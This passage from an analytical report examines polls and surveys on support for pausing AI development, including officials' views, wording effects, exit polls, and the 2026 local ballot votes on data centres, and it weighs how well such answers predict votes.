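In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

The questions were the same in both years, so wording cannot explain the rise. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and Hatz and colleagues consider it a likely cause, although they cannot rule out others. Public concern also rose sharply in that period, and whatever changed opinion elsewhere evidently affected local officials too.

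Of these officials, 52% also felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years, so we would expect question wording to affect their answers. Hatz and colleagues found that 80% supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but both descriptions are hard to object to and neither mentions a drawback. Their main findings cover many policies, from retraining to a universal basic income, but not a pause or a ban on AI development.

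The evidence on how politicians respond to framing comes from subjects other than AI. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with non-politicians. The politicians were more inclined to stick with a policy when it was presented as the status quo, and framing strongly affected their choices about risk. If this carries over to AI, legislators' answers could depend on what the question presents as the status quo, though legislators who have already taken a public position on a pause may be less affected by wording.

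### From these groups to "elite opinion"

Response rates in these surveys of researchers were low: 15% in Grace and colleagues' survey, 6.2% in Dreksler and colleagues' and, according to AI Impacts, 4% in a large survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. The low rates matter more for the overall levels of opinion than for the comparisons between wordings.

In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress. If researchers with that preference had been twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among everyone invited would be

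0.35 / (2 − 0.35) ≈ 0.21

or 21%. If they had been half as likely to reply, it would be about 52%. Nothing suggests a bias that large in either direction. AI Impacts found that women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84% of it. The latter gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction, so their absence would have lowered the survey's figures slightly. But the reassuring check on people who had thought little about the subject applies to the extinction estimates and not to preferences about pace.

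Researchers also have a professional interest in the answer, because slower AI progress could mean less funding and fewer jobs. The survey's question about pace covered the whole field, including respondents' own work. Academics might be more likely to support a pause on training only the most powerful systems, which would leave most of their research unaffected. Employees of the companies that train those systems have more to lose from such a pause, and a sample of published authors may represent them poorly.

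A private answer can also differ from a public position. Grace and colleagues promised to anonymise their results, so respondents could be frank, but their answers did not commit them to anything. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A survey that asked only whether they wanted AI to go slower would count both as supporters, though neither had offered to slow down alone. Legislators, too, may answer a private survey differently from how they vote, because their party, donors and opponents will see a vote for a pause.

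### Wordings that remain untested

Nobody seems to have randomised the wording of a question about pausing AI among researchers, legislators, congressional staff or civil servants. The untested comparisons include:

- "pause" against "slow", "moratorium" or "ban"
- a six-month halt against one that lasts until researchers have shown AI to be safe
- a question that mentions delayed cures or competition with China against one that does not
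- a halt that companies agree among themselves against one that the law imposes.

A wording experiment on researchers would be practical. If each of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey had answered one of two versions of a question about a pause, the margin of error on the difference between the versions would have been less than 4 percentage points.

A wording experiment is much harder to run on Congress, which has only 535 voting members. If 15% of them replied, each of two versions would get about 40 answers, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 22 points. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, so the same response rate would give more than 500 answers per version and a margin of about 6 points.

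## Whether poll answers predict votes and political priorities

Data for Progress found in September 2026 that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders-Casar bill. That figure does not show how many of them feel strongly about it, how many will think the same next year, or how many would vote against a candidate who opposed it. People can sincerely support a pause on AI and forget about it when the survey ends. Evidence on these points comes from questions about worry and priorities, from exit polls, and from dozens of local votes in November 2026 on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

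### Worry in daily life

In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Most (72%) worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The researchers wanted a simpler measure than YouGov's question about concern over extinction, because people might call themselves "concerned" if they think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it.

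Since 51% supported a pause in the same poll, at least 23% of adults supported one while worrying little or not at all. People can support a policy without worrying about the issue, just as most want strict rules on aircraft maintenance but rarely think about it. People who worried more about AI were more likely to support a pause, but many supporters probably cared too little to act on their view. Rethink Priorities notes that it had no comparable figures for other issues, so it could be normal for 72% of adults to worry this little about an issue.

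Worry has grown since April 2023. In early 2025, 56% of respondents told Rethink Priorities that they worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%). Nearly all of the increase in worry came before the second half of 2024. A randomly chosen respondent in early 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, but only a 51% chance of being more worried than one from July to September 2024 (50% would mean no change).

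### Rankings and urgency ratings

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by the US polling firm Blue Rose Research, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance in January 2026, although AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. But four months later, in *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 40% of 1,002 registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent.

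Voters can rate AI as urgent and still rank it low, because they can call any number of issues urgent but must put some behind others when ranking them. Suppose every voter scores 28 issues at 9 out of 10 for urgency, AI at 8 and ten other issues lower. They all consider AI urgent, but it ranks 29th of 39.

The ranking is the better guide to whether AI will decide elections, because a voter has only one vote in each race and must weigh all the issues together. The rating is more useful to a politician who wants to know whether voters would welcome a bill on AI. The rating does not show that voters want AI slowed, since "regulation" could mean age limits on chatbots.

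A low ranking could also understate how much people think about AI. Blue Rose Research argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, so someone who names jobs or prices as their main issue may be thinking partly about AI. In its March 2026 surveys, 79% were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer job opportunities. But some of this concern probably came from the question. In the same surveys, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, while 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason. As with YouGov's questions about extinction, the second figure should be at least as high as the first, because "any reason" includes AI.

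AI still ranked low just before the midterm elections. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In the Associated Press's survey of people who voted, about 4 in 10 named the economy and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

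### What voters said had influenced them

By contrast, *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC News exit polls said AI and data centres were a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress.

NBC asked voters to rate each issue separately. 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. These percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues a crucial or major factor. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who cared only about a building site near their home could have answered "crucial".

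A split-sample experiment by the polling company TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, found that the share of voters who said data centres had influenced their vote depended on how the question was asked. TrueDot asked a random half of 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked a follow-up question only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote.

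The 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points before weighting, so chance cannot explain it. Lundry thinks people tend to say an issue mattered at least a little when a pollster asks how much it mattered, and that many will say it didn't matter if the pollster first offers them that answer. Some people whom the issue influenced slightly may also have decided that the influence was too small for a "yes". An exit poll that uses only the direct question can therefore report that a majority of voters cared about an issue when a filter question would have found that a third did.

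OpenAI has an interest in playing down opposition to data centres, but TrueDot's other main finding, that 3% put data centres first, matches NBC's October poll. Even 3% can matter in a close race. If four-fifths of these voters choose the candidate who opposes data centres, instead of dividing evenly, that candidate's margin grows by 1.8 points.

People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), but Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. Reason notes that Democrats who featured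 data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little advantage on the issue. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new theme.

An issue can only change votes if people see a difference between the candidates, and on AI many do not. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. AI could therefore influence elections more if the parties took clearly opposed positions on it.

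### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, and defeated 13 that would have favoured them. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

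Lundry counted 47 measures. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them and took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Polls had also found more opposition than support. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral, so opponents made up 70% of those who took a side. In Maine, a university poll found 72% opposed to data centre construction, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, and restrictions won an average of 74% in seven local votes on moratoriums and pauses.

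Such close agreement is partly luck. Opposition was still growing between the Annenberg survey and the election, and the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Many held a vote because a developer wanted to build a data centre there or because residents had petitioned against one. The results are still good evidence that people who tell pollsters they oppose a local data centre mean it.

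Lundry also compared results by the type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the side favouring restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that did not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

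The remaining measure, which set financial conditions for developers in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87%.

Full bans did no worse than moratoriums, which is weak evidence against the idea that people reject a ban but accept a pause. All seven moratoriums and pauses were in Maine, so the comparison also reflects differences between states, and four bans are too few to establish much.

Ballot wording may also have mattered. Restrictions averaged 76% of the vote in the 38 measures whose text mentioned data centres, and 64% in the nine that did not. Those nine include the only defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the other eight average about 69%, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7. Most of the nine were also procedural rules, which voters might have liked less regardless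 of wording.

### Opposing a data centre and opposing AI

Many people who vote against a data centre do not object to AI. Draeger (2026), in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, cites a Gallup poll of people concerned about construction in their area. Half mentioned the drain on resources such as water and energy, while 14% mentioned negative views of AI itself. When TrueDot asked about worries over data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger about utility costs and pollution, and a demand for more say over what companies build nearby.

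A November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans found that expectations about local quality of life mattered more than any other factor in support for a large facility. Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist who designed the survey, says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that people judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects.

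Opposition to data centres also rises when they are closer to home. Stockton University found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. A pause on training AI models has no location, so it would not gain support from those extra 25 points of local opposition.

Some people oppose a nearby data centre without favouring a pause on AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which supporters of Trump's MAGA movement preferred continued development of advanced AI to a pause by about 55% to 27%. Yet 40% of them opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 29% supported one. The difference between the 40% and the 27% means that at least 13% of these voters held both views.

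Companies need data centres to train and run AI systems, so enough local bans could slow AI development whatever the voters' reasons. A minority of opponents do object to data centres because of AI itself. But a 73% vote against data centres does not mean that 73% of voters support slowing AI.

### What a campaign could do to a majority

No state appears to have voted on pausing AI development, so there is no result to compare with the polls. The local votes on data centres are an imperfect guide to how a statewide vote would go, because AI companies would have far more reason to spend money against a statewide pause than against a ban in one small town. In Wilmington, Ohio, where about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings, the developer's deal had collapsed months before election day, according to Lundry. That probably left supporters of the rezonings with little reason to campaign.

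How easily a campaign could overturn a poll majority depends on how many people have not taken a side. Rethink Priorities' poll found 51% for a pause and 25% against. The pause would win 67% of the vote if everyone else stayed at home, but only 51% if they all voted no, and then a loss of slightly more than one point would defeat it. The 68% support for the Sanders-Casar bill is much safer. Even if every undecided voter opposed the bill, opponents would still have to win over more than a quarter of its supporters.

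Losses of about that size are possible. When America's New Majority Project asked voters about China, support for limits on AI fell from 66% to 50%, a loss of 24% of the original supporters. The same proportional loss would reduce 68% to about 52%, and 51% to about 39%. But in a real campaign, voters would also hear from supporters of the pause, so the loss might be smaller.

A campaign could also increase support, particularly if a serious accident happened during it. Analysts usually compare an early poll with the final vote, but some people who answer polls never vote, so a difference could reflect turnout, persuasion or both. To separate the two, pollsters would need to interview the same registered voters before, during and after the campaign, then check official records to see who voted.

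### Whether people keep the same view

Opinion on data centres has changed quickly. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* gives results from three surveys of US voters about building data centres across the country.

| Date | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| December 2025 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| April 2026 | 36% | 53% | 11% |

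Support for data centres fell by 29 points in 13 months. If the samples are comparable, at least 29 in every 100 voters stopped supporting them. The fall coincided with large construction projects in many communities and public hearings about them. Treating the initial 65% support as settled opinion would have led to badly wrong predictions about the 2026 ballot measures.

The same could happen with a pause on AI, in either direction. AI's rank of 29th among 39 issues in January 2026 and a current majority for a pause are therefore both poor guides to AI's importance in later elections.

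General attitudes to AI seem steadier. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, Americans' average agreement that AI poses significant danger barely changed in Rethink Priorities' surveys, and their agreement with accelerating AI rose very slightly. But Converse's work on non-attitudes showed that aggregate results can stay the same while many individuals switch sides.

Suppose two polls a year apart each find 60% in favour of a pause. If everyone kept the same view, 60% of the public supported it both times. If people's answers in the second poll are unrelated to their answers in the first, only 36% did (0.6 × 0.6). The lowest possible figure is 20%, if everyone who opposed a pause or was unsure in one poll supported it in the other. A bill that takes two years to pass needs lasting supporters, and neither poll measures how many there are.

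Battiston and colleagues questioned the same people twice, two months apart, but about government intervention on automation rather than slowing AI. Pew Research Center and AP-NORC both have standing panels, so either could ask the same people the same question about a pause twice, a year apart. If 1,000 people answered both times, the margin of error on the share who supported a pause both times would be about 3 percentage points before weighting. In the first round, the pollster could also ask how strongly people held their view, then check whether those who felt strongly were less likely to change it.
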